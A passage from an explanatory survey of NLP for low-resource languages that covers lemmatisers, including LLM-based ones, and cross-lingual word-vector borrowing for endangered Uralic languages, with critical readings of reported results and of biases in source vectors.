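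The Somali lemmatiser that Mohamed and Mohamed (2023) describe in *Lexicon and Rule-Based Word Lemmatization Approach for the Somali Language* is of the first kind, though much simpler than a transducer. Somali has over 22 million speakers, and as far as the two developers know nobody had built a lemmatiser for it before. They compiled a lexicon of 1,247 root words and 7,173 related forms, with advice from the Somali Language Academy. The program looks each word up in the lexicon and, if that fails, tries a list of patterns. One pattern assigns any word that begins with *jilc*, *jilic* or *jileec* to the root *jilci* ("soften"). They tested it on 120 documents:

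| Type of text | Documents | Average length in words | "Accuracy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, full articles | 10 | 176 | 57.0% |
| News, opening paragraphs | 75 | 75 | 60.6% |
| Text messages | 5 | 25 | 68.6% |
| Social media posts | 30 | 21 | 95.9% |

"Accuracy" here is the number of words for which the program found a root, divided by the length of the document after removing very common words, repeated words and punctuation. It measures coverage, so a word that matched the wrong pattern would count as a success. The social media posts scored 27 points higher than the text messages, which were about as short. Mohamed and Mohamed suggest that the method works best on short texts, but a likelier explanation is that the posts happened to use words in the lexicon, which the developers had compiled partly from social media vocabulary. The news figures are probably the better guide, and there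 the program found no root for about four words in ten.

### Learning from a thousand words

Bergmanis and Goldwater studied how accurate a lemmatiser could become when trained on 1,000 annotated words. Their model, Lematus, is a neural network that reads a word letter by letter, with up to 20 characters of context on either side, and writes out the lemma in the same way. They found that accuracy depends on which 1,000 words the annotators choose. Running text repeats common words, so 1,000 words of it contain far fewer different forms. Averaged over five languages, Lematus got 46% of forms right after training on 1,000 words of running text and 55% after training on 1,000 different words.

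They then added examples that required no new annotation. UniMorph, a public collection of inflection tables, gives the lemma for each form it lists. The program skipped forms that belong to two lemmas, such as Latvian *ceļi*, and for each remaining form took a Wikipedia sentence that contained it. Average accuracy over ten languages rose from 57.7% without these examples to 65.3% with 1,000, 69.5% with 5,000 and 70.9% with 10,000.

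These percentages count each distinct form once, which makes the test hard because rare forms count as much as common ones. On running text, the best of these models got 77% of words right. A model trained on 10,000 words of ordinary annotated text got 85%, so the tables only partly made up for the missing annotation. One reason is that the tables cover only nouns, verbs and adjectives. In Latvian, 41% of the errors made only by the model with the added tables were in other kinds of words, such as pronouns.

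The ten languages included Russian, Czech and Turkish, so the scarcity was artificial. The method would not work for a language with no inflection tables and no Wikipedia.

In the same year, Malaviya, Wu and Cotterell (2019), in *A Simple Joint Model for Improved Contextual Neural Lemmatization*, tried to get more out of each annotated sentence. Treebanks usually record a morphological tag for each word, such as "noun, accusative, singular", as well as its lemma. Lematus ignores the tags. Malaviya and colleagues' model first predicts the tags *m* for the words *w* of a sentence, and then predicts each lemma *ℓ* from the word and its tag:

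$$p(\ell, m \mid w) = p(m \mid w)\prod_{i} p(\ell_i \mid m_i, w_i)$$

The method made little difference on average over 20 languages, scoring 95.4% against 95.0% for Lematus. But the gains were mostly in languages with small treebanks, and the rank correlation between treebank size and improvement was −0.845. Latvian, whose treebank has 28,000 words, gained 1.4 points, while German, with 227,000, lost 0.3. The paper also recommends the method for languages with complex morphology, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The correlation between the number of different tags and the improvement was 0.21, which could easily be chance with 20 languages.

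Their results by language give a picture of trained lemmatisers around 2019:

| Language | Words in treebank | Correct lemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 261,000 | 98.9% |
| Italian | 236,000 | 97.9% |
| Hungarian | 16,700 | 96.1% |
| Turkish | 31,200 | 95.8% |
| Latvian | 28,000 | 88.7% |
| Estonian | 17,000 | 85.8% |

Small treebanks account for the worst scores, but Hungarian did well with the smallest treebank. Some errors came from the annotation. For example, the Latvian treebank gave adjectives different lemmas for different genders, which its maintainers later corrected. In Estonian, the most common mistake was to leave off *-ma*, the infinitive ending that dictionaries use for verbs. This would not harm word vectors if the lemmatiser reduced every form of a verb to the same bare stem, but a dictionary search for that stem would fail.

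All these scores also come from tests on the same kind of text the lemmatisers were trained on, and few users have such text. When Toporkov and Agerri (2023) tested lemmatisers on other kinds of text in *On the Role of Morphological Information for Contextual Lemmatization*, those with simple part-of-speech tags or no grammatical information did best. So for a small language, detailed tags may help less than Malaviya and colleagues' results suggest.

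### Large language models as lemmatisers

A large language model can lemmatise without a treebank if the user describes the task and gives a few examples. *Investigating Large Language Models' Linguistic Abilities for Text Preprocessing* (2025) compared such models with traditional lemmatisers in five languages, and the language models did better in most of them. Toporkov, Akbik and Agerri (2025), in *Lemma Dilemma*, provide figures for 12 languages, using translations of the same sentences. The language models saw four worked examples. For comparison, the last column gives XLM-RoBERTa, a smaller multilingual model, after training on 800 annotated sentences of the language in question:

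| Language | Claude 3.7 | Mistral Large | Qwen 2.5 (7B) | XLM-RoBERTa, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98% | 97% | 78% | 97% |
| French | 98% | 97% | 70% | 98% |
| Russian | 96% | 95% | 89% | 94% |
| English | 94% | 96% | 81% | 97% |
| Icelandic | 94% | 90% | 62% | 89% |
| Finnish | 93% | 89% | 65% | 86% |
| Turkish | 85% | 81% | 66% | 88% |

For Icelandic and Finnish, the two best language models beat the model trained on each language, which is encouraging for languages with no treebank. The spread between languages was 13 points for Claude and 27 for the small Qwen model. The wider spread matters because small models are the easiest for a university department or a volunteer project to run. The smallest Llama model tested produced nothing coherent in 10 of the 12 languages.

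The Turkish figure needs some caution because Claude scored 94% on a different Turkish corpus. The difference of about ten points depends on the texts or the annotators' conventions. Language models also make mistakes that ordinary lemmatisers don't, such as skipping words. Mistral left out Basque verb forms like *egingo* ("will do") for no reason the researchers could see.

None of these languages is very short of text. The gap is wider in Vidal-Gorène, Kindt and Cafiero (2026), *Under-resourced studies of under-resourced languages*, which covers four historical languages. With 500 annotated words in the prompt, GPT-4o got 94% of lemmas right in Ancient Greek, 76% in Classical Armenian, 74% in Old Georgian and 64% in Syriac, on texts of about 300 words from a different work. With no examples, it got 25% in Syriac. The annotation scheme partly explains the low Syriac scores. Syriac attaches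 prepositions and conjunctions to the following word, and the model had to split them off with a special symbol in nearly half the words of the test, so some of its errors were formatting mistakes.

A conventional neural lemmatiser trained on 5,000 words did much worse, scoring 25% in Syriac and 60% in Armenian. However, Vidal-Gorène and colleagues note that the same type of lemmatiser had earlier passed 91% in Armenian, Georgian and Syriac when trained on curated corpora. The language model therefore seems most useful when hardly any annotation exists, and they recommend using it to produce a first draft that scholars then correct. It can also be combined with a dictionary. Toporkov and colleagues cite work on Erzya and Skolt Sámi, two endangered relatives of Finnish, in which ChatGPT used dictionary entries to choose between possible lemmas and came close to a human annotator.

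Yiddish has about a million speakers and the lowest scores. Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *MameLoshnLM*, counted only words whose lemma differs from the form in the text, so a program that copied every word unchanged would get zero. Five general-purpose open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 3.4% and 36.5%. These scores aren't comparable with the ones above, which include words that need no change. Llama 3.1 correctly lemmatised 85% of the regular forms of "to have" but only 5% of past participles, which usually add *ge-* at the front and are often irregular. It mostly copied forms of the irregular verb "to be" unchanged.

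Katz and colleagues then trained Llama further on 915 million words of Yiddish, mostly from digitised books. Its score on participles rose to 51%, and its overall score rose from 19.7% to 31.9%. Gemma 2, which had no special Yiddish training, still scored higher overall, at 36.5%. Larger models would probably do better, since Toporkov and colleagues found that the score for Icelandic rose from 62% to 80% between the smallest and largest Qwen models they tested.

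Most of the models in these three studies are now more than a year old. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) includes newer ones, such as Gemma 4. It tested general linguistic ability rather than lemmatisation, and guessing would score 50%. The best models reached almost 99% in the languages with the most data, and all models scored between 60% and 69% in languages with little or no data. Lemmatisation probably follows the same pattern.

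Researchers disagree about whether poor lemmatisation is caused by a shortage of text or by difficult grammar. One way to separate the two is to have a model inflect invented words, which it can't have memorised. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) reports that accuracy depended mainly on the number of speakers and the amount of training data. An earlier test of this type, cited by Toporkov and colleagues, found that grammatical complexity mattered more. The lemmatisation scores are inconclusive. Turkish scores below Icelandic despite having far more speakers, which suggests that the cause is grammar or annotation, but Russian is highly inflected and scores nearly as well as Spanish.

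### Do character-based vectors make lemmatisers unnecessary?

A poor lemmatiser matters less when training vectors with fastText, which pools the evidence from related forms, if endings are regular, as they are for the Hungarian word for "hat". fastText works less well for pairs like *go* and *went*, or for the Yiddish verb "to be", whose forms have few letters in common.

The studies that trained vectors both with and without lemmatisation give a mixed answer. Ahmed and Mehler trained German vectors on a corpus of 59 million sentences and another of 617 million, using a relative of word2vec that has no character sequences. They then used the vectors in a program that finds names in text. The scores are F-scores, which penalise both missed names and false ones, with 100 as the maximum:

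| Test set | 59M sentences, plain | 59M, lemmatised | 617M, plain | 617M, lemmatised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL | 80.81 | 82.94 | 83.29 | 83.14 |
| GermEval | 81.97 | 82.47 | 83.14 | 82.53 |
| TüBa-D/Z | 88.95 | 88.27 | 89.26 | 89.24 |

Lemmatising clearly helped only with the smaller corpus on the CoNLL test, where it did nearly as much good as ten times more text. With the larger corpus it made little difference. The table compares lower-case text throughout. When Ahmed and Mehler lemmatised the larger corpus but kept its capital letters, the CoNLL score was 83.64, slightly above the 83.29 for plain text and their best on that test. Lemmatising did not help on TüBa-D/Z, which has by far the most annotated names, perhaps because the program could learn what it needed from those. Ahmed and Mehler conclude that lemmatising makes results less dependent on corpus size and so holds promise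 for low-resource languages. That is reasonable but untested here. They count German as low-resource, which is true only by comparison with English, and their "small" corpus is far larger than what most languages have.

Results for Russian are similar. *Russian Language Datasets in the Digitial Humanities Domain* (2019) tested vectors trained on a small amount of text, two series of novels, and found that lemmatising first had a strong and consistent benefit. Kutuzov and Kuzmenko (2019), in *To lemmatize or not to lemmatize*, test the objection more directly because they used ELMo, an early contextual model that builds its words from characters. When the task was to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words, lemmatising was unnecessary for English but gave small, consistent improvements for Russian. Character information therefore seems to remove most of the need for lemmas in training, though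 not quite all of it in a language with many endings. Liu's review similarly concludes that good morphological processing still helps such languages despite the newer methods.

All three experiments used good lemmatisers, for German, Russian or English. A language with very little text has more to gain from pooling the forms of each word, but its lemmatiser is also likely to get a quarter of the words wrong. None of the experiments tested whether such a lemmatiser is better than none. For a language with regular endings and a poor lemmatiser, fastText on unlemmatised text is probably the safer choice.

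Outside training, the objection mostly fails. A vector can show that two forms are similar, but not that they are the same word. The nearest neighbours of a fastText vector include other words with the same ending, while a reader who looks up a verb needs one particular entry. Corpus searches also need forms of the same word to be linked. Historians use the Yiddish material to find information in Holocaust testimonies and old newspapers, and a search for a verb will miss its participles unless the software connects them. Some methods also build vectors from dictionaries instead of running text, or use a bilingual dictionary to match the vectors of two languages. Dictionaries list lemmas, so software has to lemmatise each inflected word in a text before it can use those vectors.

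## Can an endangered language borrow its vectors from larger languages?

A language with a good dictionary but almost no running text can, in principle, take its word vectors from a larger language. If the dictionary translates Moksha *pine* as "dog", a program can look up the English vector for *dog* and assign it to *pine*. Alnajjar (2021), in *When Word Embeddings Become Endangered*, tried this with four endangered relatives of Finnish: Erzya, Moksha and Komi-Zyrian, spoken mainly in Russia, and Skolt Sami, spoken by a few hundred people, mostly in Finland.

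Each of the four has a finite-state transducer and a digital dictionary, largely thanks to one linguist, Jack Rueter. Each also has a treebank, but a small one:

| Language | Translations into Finnish | Into Russian | Into English | Treebank sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erzya | 14,344 | 7,608 | 1,998 | 1,690 |
| Moksha | – | 37 | 13,589 | 167 |
| Komi-Zyrian | 2,046 | 10,585 | 1,113 | 435 |
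| Skolt Sami | 27,522 | 6,026 | 6,913 | 104 |

(Moksha has Finnish translations too, but they were missing from the repository.) The treebanks contain 2,396 sentences between them, far too few to train vectors from scratch. Alnajjar therefore went about it as follows:

1. He took ready-made vectors for English (from Wikipedia and news), Russian (from news) and Finnish (from web pages), and compressed them from 300, 300 and 200 numbers per word to 100.
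2. He mapped the Russian and Finnish vectors onto the English ones, so that translations would lie close together in one shared space.
3. He gave each word in an endangered language's dictionary the average of the vectors of its translations.
4. He continued training on the treebank sentences, to adjust the vectors to the way the language itself uses its words.
5. He mapped each language once more, onto the larger language with the most translations: Finnish for Erzya and Skolt Sami, Russian for Komi-Zyrian and English for Moksha.

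### Rotating one set of vectors onto another

Skip-gram starts from random numbers, so the axes of two separately trained sets of vectors are unrelated. *Dog* might point north in the English set while Finnish *koira* points east. Vector mapping rotates one whole set so that translations line up as closely as possible. Alnajjar used MUSE, a program that Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) describe in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*. MUSE can work without a bilingual dictionary, but he gave it one.

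Let the columns of a matrix *X* be the vectors of some words in one language, and the columns of *Y* the vectors of their translations, in the same order. The mapping is the matrix *W* that brings *WX* closest to *Y*:

$$W^* = \underset{W \in O_d}{\arg\min}\ \|WX - Y\|_F = UV^\top, \quad \text{where } U\Sigma V^\top = \text{SVD}(YX^\top)$$

Here ‖·‖*_F* is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and *O_d* is the set of *d* × *d* orthogonal matrices (*d* = 100 in Alnajjar's case). An orthogonal matrix rotates all the vectors together, possibly with a reflection, and leaves every length and angle unchanged. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes (Σ) and another rotation. The solution keeps only the two rotations.

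To see why, expand the square of the quantity to minimise:

$$\|WX - Y\|^2 = \|X\|^2 + \|Y\|^2 - 2\,\text{tr}(WXY^\top)$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first two terms are fixed, so the best *W* makes the trace as large as possible. Since *XY*ᵀ = *V*Σ*U*ᵀ, the trace equals tr(Σ*U*ᵀ*WV*). The matrix *U*ᵀ*WV* is orthogonal as well, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and Σ has only non-negative numbers on its diagonal. The trace is therefore largest when *U*ᵀ*WV* has ones all along its diagonal, which means that *W* = *UV*ᵀ.

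MUSE then refines the result by finding pairs of frequent words that are each other's nearest neighbours across the two languages, using them as a new dictionary and solving the same problem again. Alnajjar ran 20 rounds of this for Russian and Finnish and five for each endangered language.

Allowing only rotations makes the method robust to bad dictionaries. *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax* (2017) used a makeshift English–Italian dictionary of words spelled the same in both languages. Its rotation-only method still found the right translation 40% of the time, compared with 1% for an older method that allowed any linear mapping.

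A rotation can't change the shape of a set of vectors. Suppose the words for "dog" and "cat" are 30° apart in one language and 60° apart in the other. The best rotation still leaves each word 15° away from its translation. Across thousands of words these errors add up, so the method works only to the extent that the two sets already have similar shapes.

### Words with several translations, and words that share one

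Averaging causes a different problem. Finnish *kuusi* means both "six" and "spruce". Suppose a program had to build its vector from the English translations, and that the vector for *six* was (1, 0) and the one for *spruce* (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5), and its cosine with each of them is

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2}\times 1} \approx 0.71$$

which is an angle of 45°. The new vector is close to neither meaning, and its nearest neighbours are whatever words happen to lie between numbers and trees. With four unrelated translations the cosine with each would fall to 0.5. Averaging does little harm when the translations are near-synonyms, or when they are the same word in Finnish, Russian and English, provided the mapping has put those three close together. If it hasn't, even a word with a single meaning ends up in the middle of nowhere.

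Conversely, words that share all their translations get the same vector. Alnajjar lists the nearest words in each language to about a dozen English words, and the Erzya words *avtomobil'* and *avtomashina* have exactly the same similarity to *car*, 0.7716. These two are synonyms, so nothing is lost. But where a language makes a distinction that the larger language lacks, the vectors would lose it unless the treebank contains enough examples of both words to give them different vectors.

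### Why the Moksha scores are nearly perfect

In the same list, Moksha *pine* has a similarity of 0.998 to English *dog*, and *kata* has 0.999 to *cat*. Finnish *koira* reaches only 0.71 with *dog*, although Finnish has far more text. The Moksha scores are high because of how Alnajjar built the vectors, so they don't show that Moksha is the best-aligned language in the study. All but 37 of the 13,626 Moksha translations are English. A Moksha word with one English translation starts with an exact copy of the English word's vector, so their cosine is 1. Further training on 167 sentences hardly changes the Moksha vector, and the last step maps Moksha back onto English.

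A score of 0.999 therefore shows that the program found the dictionary entry, but it isn't evidence of how Moksha speakers use the word. The list also gives *pine* ("dog") as a neighbour of English *cat*, at 0.75, probably just because *cat* and *dog* are similar in English.

The results for Komi-Zyrian, which took most of its vectors from Russian, are very different. The three Komi words nearest to *cat* mean "tortoise", "python" and "monkey", and the word nearest to *France* means "strike" (industrial action).

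### The sentiment test

Alnajjar's only test on a practical task was in Erzya. He picked 22 positive sentences from the treebank, such as "It is a warm day", and 23 negative ones, such as "The boy felt a little ashamed", judging them by their English and Finnish translations. He trained a classifier on English film reviews, representing each word by its vector. To classify an Erzya sentence, the program replaced each lemma with the closest English vector and then treated the sentence as English.

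| Test | Correct |
|---|---|
| English film reviews | 83.5% |
| The 45 sentences in English | 75.5% |
| The 45 sentences in Erzya | 53.3% |
| The 45 sentences in Erzya, with Finnish vectors added | 57.8% |

A program that always answered "negative" would get 23 of the 45 sentences right, or 51.1%. The classifier got 24 right, and 26 with help from Finnish. The standard error of a score on 45 sentences is √(0.5 × 0.5/45), or about 7 points, so neither result is distinguishable from guessing. Someone tossing a coin would get 26 or more right about one time in five.

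The paper's abstract says that the model "achieved a high accuracy", which is true only of English. In the text, Alnajjar calls the Erzya result respectable because the test differed from the training data in both language and genre, using sentences from novels instead of film reviews. But the English versions of the test sentences come from the same novels, and accuracy fell only 8 points with the change of genre. It fell another 18 to 22 points from English to Erzya.

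### When mapping fails

One possible cause is the mapping. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested the assumption that vector spaces have similar shapes. They took the ten most frequent English nouns and their German translations, linked each noun to its nearest neighbours in its own language, and found that the two networks already differed. They then used MUSE to translate words, once without any dictionary and once with identically spelt words as a makeshift dictionary. These are the percentages of words for which the nearest neighbour was a correct translation:

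| Language pair | No dictionary | Identically spelt words |
|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| English–Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| English–Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% |
| English–Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% |
| English–Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.6% | 24.4% |

Finnish still scored zero without a dictionary when its vectors were trained on 1.7 billion words, so a lack of text can't explain that failure. Estonian and Finnish, which are close relatives, map onto each other much better than either maps onto English. This supports using Finnish as the source for smaller Uralic languages, though Erzya and Komi are much more distant from Finnish than Estonian is. Matching words by identical spelling is also less useful for Erzya, Moksha and Komi, which use the Cyrillic alphabet. It could work with Russian, from which they have borrowed many words.

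Mapping without a dictionary failed even between English and Spanish when the texts came from different fields, such as parliamentary debates and medical documents, or when one set of vectors came from skip-gram and the other from CBOW, word2vec's other algorithm. *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?* (2018) reports that it also fails between two sets of English vectors produced by different algorithms, although the same sets can be mapped perfectly with a dictionary.

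A small dictionary is enough to prevent complete failure. Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?*, mapped 15 languages onto one another in 210 combinations. Without a dictionary, 87 combinations scored zero or close to it. With 500 to 1,000 translation pairs, none did, and all 210 scored higher. Later methods have made mapping without a dictionary less prone to failure. Li, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, scored between 14% and 56% when pairing English with Chinese, Japanese, Vietnamese and Thai. All four of Alnajjar's languages have dictionaries with more than 10,000 translations, so they risk a poor mapping rather than complete failure.

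Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020), in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, argue that much of the trouble with mappings comes from vectors trained on too little text. Researchers had at first blamed mainly the differences between languages. The paper's simplest experiment mapped English onto English, which should be trivial, but the score for frequent words became perfect only when the smaller corpus reached a million sentences, and for rarer words it took five million. Most low-resource languages have smaller Wikipedias than that.

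They also cut the Spanish Wikipedia down to the size of smaller ones. Their score is the average of 1/*r*, where *r* is the rank of the correct translation among the nearest neighbours, so 1 is perfect. Mapping English onto Quechua scored 0.07. Mapping it onto Spanish with a comparable dictionary scored 0.57 with all the Spanish text, but 0.04 with as little text as Quechua had. The shortage of text could therefore explain Quechua's low score without any appeal to its grammar, although both scores are too low to reveal a difference between the languages.

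Basque is a better test because it has more text. Even with equal amounts of text on the same topics, Spanish scored 0.66 and Basque 0.42. Lemmatising both languages reduced the gap from 0.24 to 0.13, which suggests that word endings were part of the problem. But both scores fell, and the gap narrowed mostly because Spanish dropped to 0.53, while Basque dropped only to 0.40.

Yorùbá shows what to expect when a low-resource language has some vectors of its own to map. *Edeflip* (Abioye and Ge, 2025) used 3,693 dictionary pairs to align English with two sets of Yorùbá vectors, one that Facebook trained on Wikipedia and one that Alabi and colleagues trained on selected text. In a test on about 160 words, the nearest neighbour was a correct translation for 12% of the words with Facebook's vectors and 19% with the selected-text vectors, when the vectors were first centred and scaled to the same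 length. Without this step, accuracy was 11% with Facebook's vectors and 7% with the selected-text vectors. The same method reaches 77% for English and Spanish.

Copying vectors from a larger language avoids these problems by assuming that word meanings are arranged the same way in both languages. Before the further training, Erzya vectors copied from Finnish are arranged exactly like the Finnish ones, so the two sets necessarily match. But measurements of how word meanings differ between languages suggest that Erzya's meanings are arranged differently.

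### Faults in the source vectors

Alnajjar attributes the weak results mostly to the vectors he started from. He calls the Russian ones "unacceptably bad" and says that many words in the Finnish set were not lemmatised or had the wrong lemma. His list of neighbours supports this. The nearest Russian word to *dog* is the verb "to catch". The nearest Finnish words to *Finland* are the names of Denmark, Norway and Estonia, but not *Suomi*, the Finnish name for Finland. He concludes that the new vectors are not mature enough to help with dictionary work, and that training vectors on existing Komi texts would be better.

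The list also has a less technical fault. The three Finnish words nearest to English *woman* are *romaninainen* ("Roma woman"), *somalinainen* ("Somali woman") and *maahanmuuttajanainen* ("immigrant woman"). Those nearest to *man* include words for a paedophile and someone who stabs people. The Finnish text came from web pages, and these associations probably reflect how news reports and online discussions mention people's sex and origin.

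Borrowing could carry such associations into a language whose speakers never wrote the texts behind them. If the Erzya words for "Roma" and "thief" each have one Finnish translation, their vectors start out as close together as the Finnish ones, and the rotation preserves that distance. Only the treebank sentences can change it, and most words occur in them rarely or never. Alnajjar did not test for this, but his Komi results contain a hint of it. The three Komi words nearest to *man* include *katarzhik* ("convict") and *doprositny* ("to interrogate"), and one of the three nearest to *woman* is *kolgotki* ("tights"). Most of the Komi vectors came from Russian news. These few words don't establish a pattern, especially since the vectors are so noisy.

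There is more systematic evidence for larger languages. Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer*, measured bias with 257 pairs of occupation words, such as Spanish *doctor* and *doctora*. They compared the distance between the masculine form and words like "he" with the distance between the feminine form and words like "she". The average gap for Spanish was 0.080. It rose to 0.089 when they mapped Spanish onto English and fell to 0.063 when they mapped it onto German. A strict rotation would have preserved distances within Spanish, so their mapping method was presumably looser. The choice of target language therefore affects bias, though the effect of English was small. *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) compared seven languages and found that bias also depends on the embedding model and, surprisingly, seems weaker in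 vectors trained on social media.

The effect can be larger for contextual models. In *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023) compared sentiment models trained on a single language with multilingual ones that learned the task from English reviews. They changed only the person in a sentence, for example from "that person" to "that Korean person", and checked whether the sentiment score changed. Across five languages, the multilingual models were usually more biased, and racial bias was much more common than gender bias. Most of the increase in bias came from multilingual pretraining rather than the English reviews.

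One recent result seems to point the other way. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, gave two commercial language models 4,900 sentence openings in English and Swahili, and concluded that bias "transforms rather than transfers". The overall rate of stereotypes was almost the same in both languages, but fewer than half of the paired completions were similar in meaning. Some of that difference may come from errors in the machine-translated Swahili prompts. In any case, these models were trained on some Swahili, whereas a copied vector contains only the larger language's associations, so there is much less reason to expect those associations to transform.

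### Later work on Uralic languages

In *Sentiment Analysis Using Aligned Word Embeddings for Uralic Languages* (2023), Alnajjar tried again with Hämäläinen and Rueter, using better materials. They dropped the Russian vectors and copied only from Finnish, using a set trained on lemmatised newspapers. They replaced Skolt Sami with Udmurt, another Uralic language of Russia, and enlarged the dictionaries with translations that a program had predicted from links between existing dictionaries. The further training used two books that exist in all the languages, about 50,000 words in each, and the test sentences came from those books.

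The new test had 35 negative and 33 positive sentences, so always answering "negative" would score 51.5%, and the standard error is about 6 points:

| Language | Correct |
|---|---|
| English | 76% |
| Finnish | 75% |
| Erzya | 69% |
| Moksha | 63% |
| Udmurt | 63% |
| Komi-Zyrian | 56% |

The Erzya result is almost three standard errors above the baseline, so these vectors carry some usable meaning. Moksha and Udmurt are borderline, and Komi is again indistinguishable from guessing. Komi may have done worst because the program had predicted 57% of its translations, compared with 10% to 22% in the other languages.

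Alnajjar and colleagues conclude that the method requires only a dictionary between the endangered language and a larger one, but they also used a transducer to lemmatise the text and two translated books. They also had to repair the English vectors, whose makers had removed very common words. These included *no* and *not*, which a sentiment classifier needs, so the team substituted the fragment *nt*, as in *don't*. The 2021 study used English vectors from the same collection and mentions no such repair, so the missing negatives may have contributed to its poor Erzya score.

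More recent projects instead borrow by training a multilingual model further on text in both small and larger languages. *LLMs for Extremely Low-Resource Finno-Ugric Languages* (2024) added Russian to the training data for Komi because Russian has influenced Komi and many of its speakers know Russian. Text is still very scarce. In the data for *Targeted Multilingual Adaptation for Low-resource Language Families* (2024), Estonian had about 1,000 times as much text as Komi, the language with the next most. Komi is also written in Cyrillic, which no large Uralic language uses. The Komi-Zyrian treebank has grown, but only to 663 sentences, all fiction, according to *Tokenization and Morphological Fidelity in Uralic NLP* (2026).

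The dictionaries may turn out to be more useful without the vectors. Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages*, had language models translate the same 68 test sentences into English. They tried this with no help, with the lemma, grammatical analysis and dictionary entry of every word in the prompt, and with tools that let the model look words up itself. An expert linguist read the translations by the strongest model, Qwen3.8-27B, and accepted those that conveyed the content of the original:

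| Language | No help | Analyses in the prompt | Look-up tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komi-Zyrian | 8 of 68 | 17 | 23 |
| Moksha | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Erzya | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Udmurt | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Without dictionary entries and grammatical analysis in the prompt, the model often produced fluent sentences unrelated to the original. It turned an Erzya sentence about a man who fires a shotgun at a merchant into one about wind and rain. Adding this information made no difference for Udmurt, whose dictionary has no English translations, which suggests that the gain in the other languages came from the dictionary, not the grammatical analysis. A language model can also use the rest of the sentence to choose between a word's translations, whereas Alnajjar's method had to average them. But the model often chooses wrongly, and even with the tools, four translations in five were unacceptable. The test involved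 one linguist and one model of moderate size, and larger models might do better.

Chelombitko and Hämäläinen also mention that no sentiment classifier exists for any of the four languages. Hämäläinen built the 2023 classifier with two other people, so their remark is probably a fair indication of how usable the borrowed vectors were.

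## What is lost when two languages divide up concepts differently?

Borrowing vectors through a dictionary assumes that a word and its translation mean much the same thing. Some words have no such translation. In Māori, a boy's younger brother is his *teina*, and a girl's younger sister is her *teina*, but a girl's younger brother is not. English has no word for this relationship. (Bella and colleagues use the same example but translate *teina* as an elder sibling. Te Aka Māori Dictionary's *teina* entry gives the younger one, and the dictionary's *tuakana* entry gives the word for the elder.)

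Linguists call this a lexical gap, but they disagree about what can fill one. Khishigsuren, Bella and colleagues (2022), in *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons*, accept fixed expressions such as *little brother* as well as single words. For them, English has a gap only where speakers have to compose a description, such as "father's elder brother". Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, accept only single words. English has a gap for *teina* by either definition, but because the definitions differ, the two groups' counts of gaps aren't comparable.

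More often, a translation exists but covers a wider or narrower range. Swahili has *mchele* for uncooked rice and *wali* for cooked rice, and Japanese has *kome* and *gohan*, while English uses *rice* for both. Where English has *uncle*, Northern Sámi has *eahki* (a father's elder brother), *čeahci* (a father's younger brother) and *eanu* (a mother's brother). If their vectors were copied from English, all three words would start with the same vector.

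Two words can also refer to the same things but have different associations. Karidi, Grossman and Abend (2024), in *Locally Measuring Cross-lingual Lexical Alignment*, found that the nearest neighbours of *pig* in English and German included foods such as butter and salt. In Arabic they were all animals, perhaps because Islam forbids pork. The same is probably true of *Finland*. Finnish text mentions the country with its own towns, ministers and weather, whereas English text more often mentions it with other countries. This may be why *Suomi* was missing from the Finnish words closest to English *Finland* in Alnajjar's vectors, although bad vectors would also explain that.

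It isn't always clear whether two words differ in meaning or only in their associations. *Crowdsourcing Lexical Diversity* (2024) treats the Arabic term *laḥm baqar* as the name of a concept specific to Arabic, "halal beef". But this is the ordinary Arabic term for beef, and an Arabic-speaking Christian can use it for beef from any butcher, halal or not.

### Comparing neighbours across languages

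In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) measured meaning alignment, the degree to which two translation equivalents have the same neighbours in their own languages. They covered 1,010 concepts in 41 languages. The words came from NorthEuraLex, a collection of word lists for 107 languages of northern Eurasia, and the vectors were fastText vectors trained on each language's Wikipedia. The calculation for one concept and two languages, A and B, has four steps:

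1. Take A's word for the concept, such as English *beautiful*, and find the 100 words on the list with the closest vectors.
2. Translate these neighbours into B, and calculate the cosine between each translation and B's word for the concept, here French *beau*.
3. Calculate the Pearson correlation between the 100 cosines in A and the 100 cosines in B.
4. Do the same from B to A, and average the two correlations.

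In symbols, steps 1 to 3 are

$$a_{A\to B} = r\Big(\big[\cos(w_A, n_i)\big]_{i=1}^{100},\ \big[\cos(w_B, t_i)\big]_{i=1}^{100}\Big)$$

where *w_A* and *w_B* are the vectors of the two words, *n_i* is a neighbour in A, *t_i* is its translation in B and *r* is the correlation.

The three closest neighbours of *beautiful* are *colourful* (0.55), *love* (0.53) and *delicate* (0.51). Their French translations have cosines of 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20 with *beau*. These three pairs alone give a correlation of 0.16, so the English order hardly predicts the French one. For *Tuesday* and Danish *tirsdag*, the closest neighbours in both languages are the other days of the week, and alignment is high.

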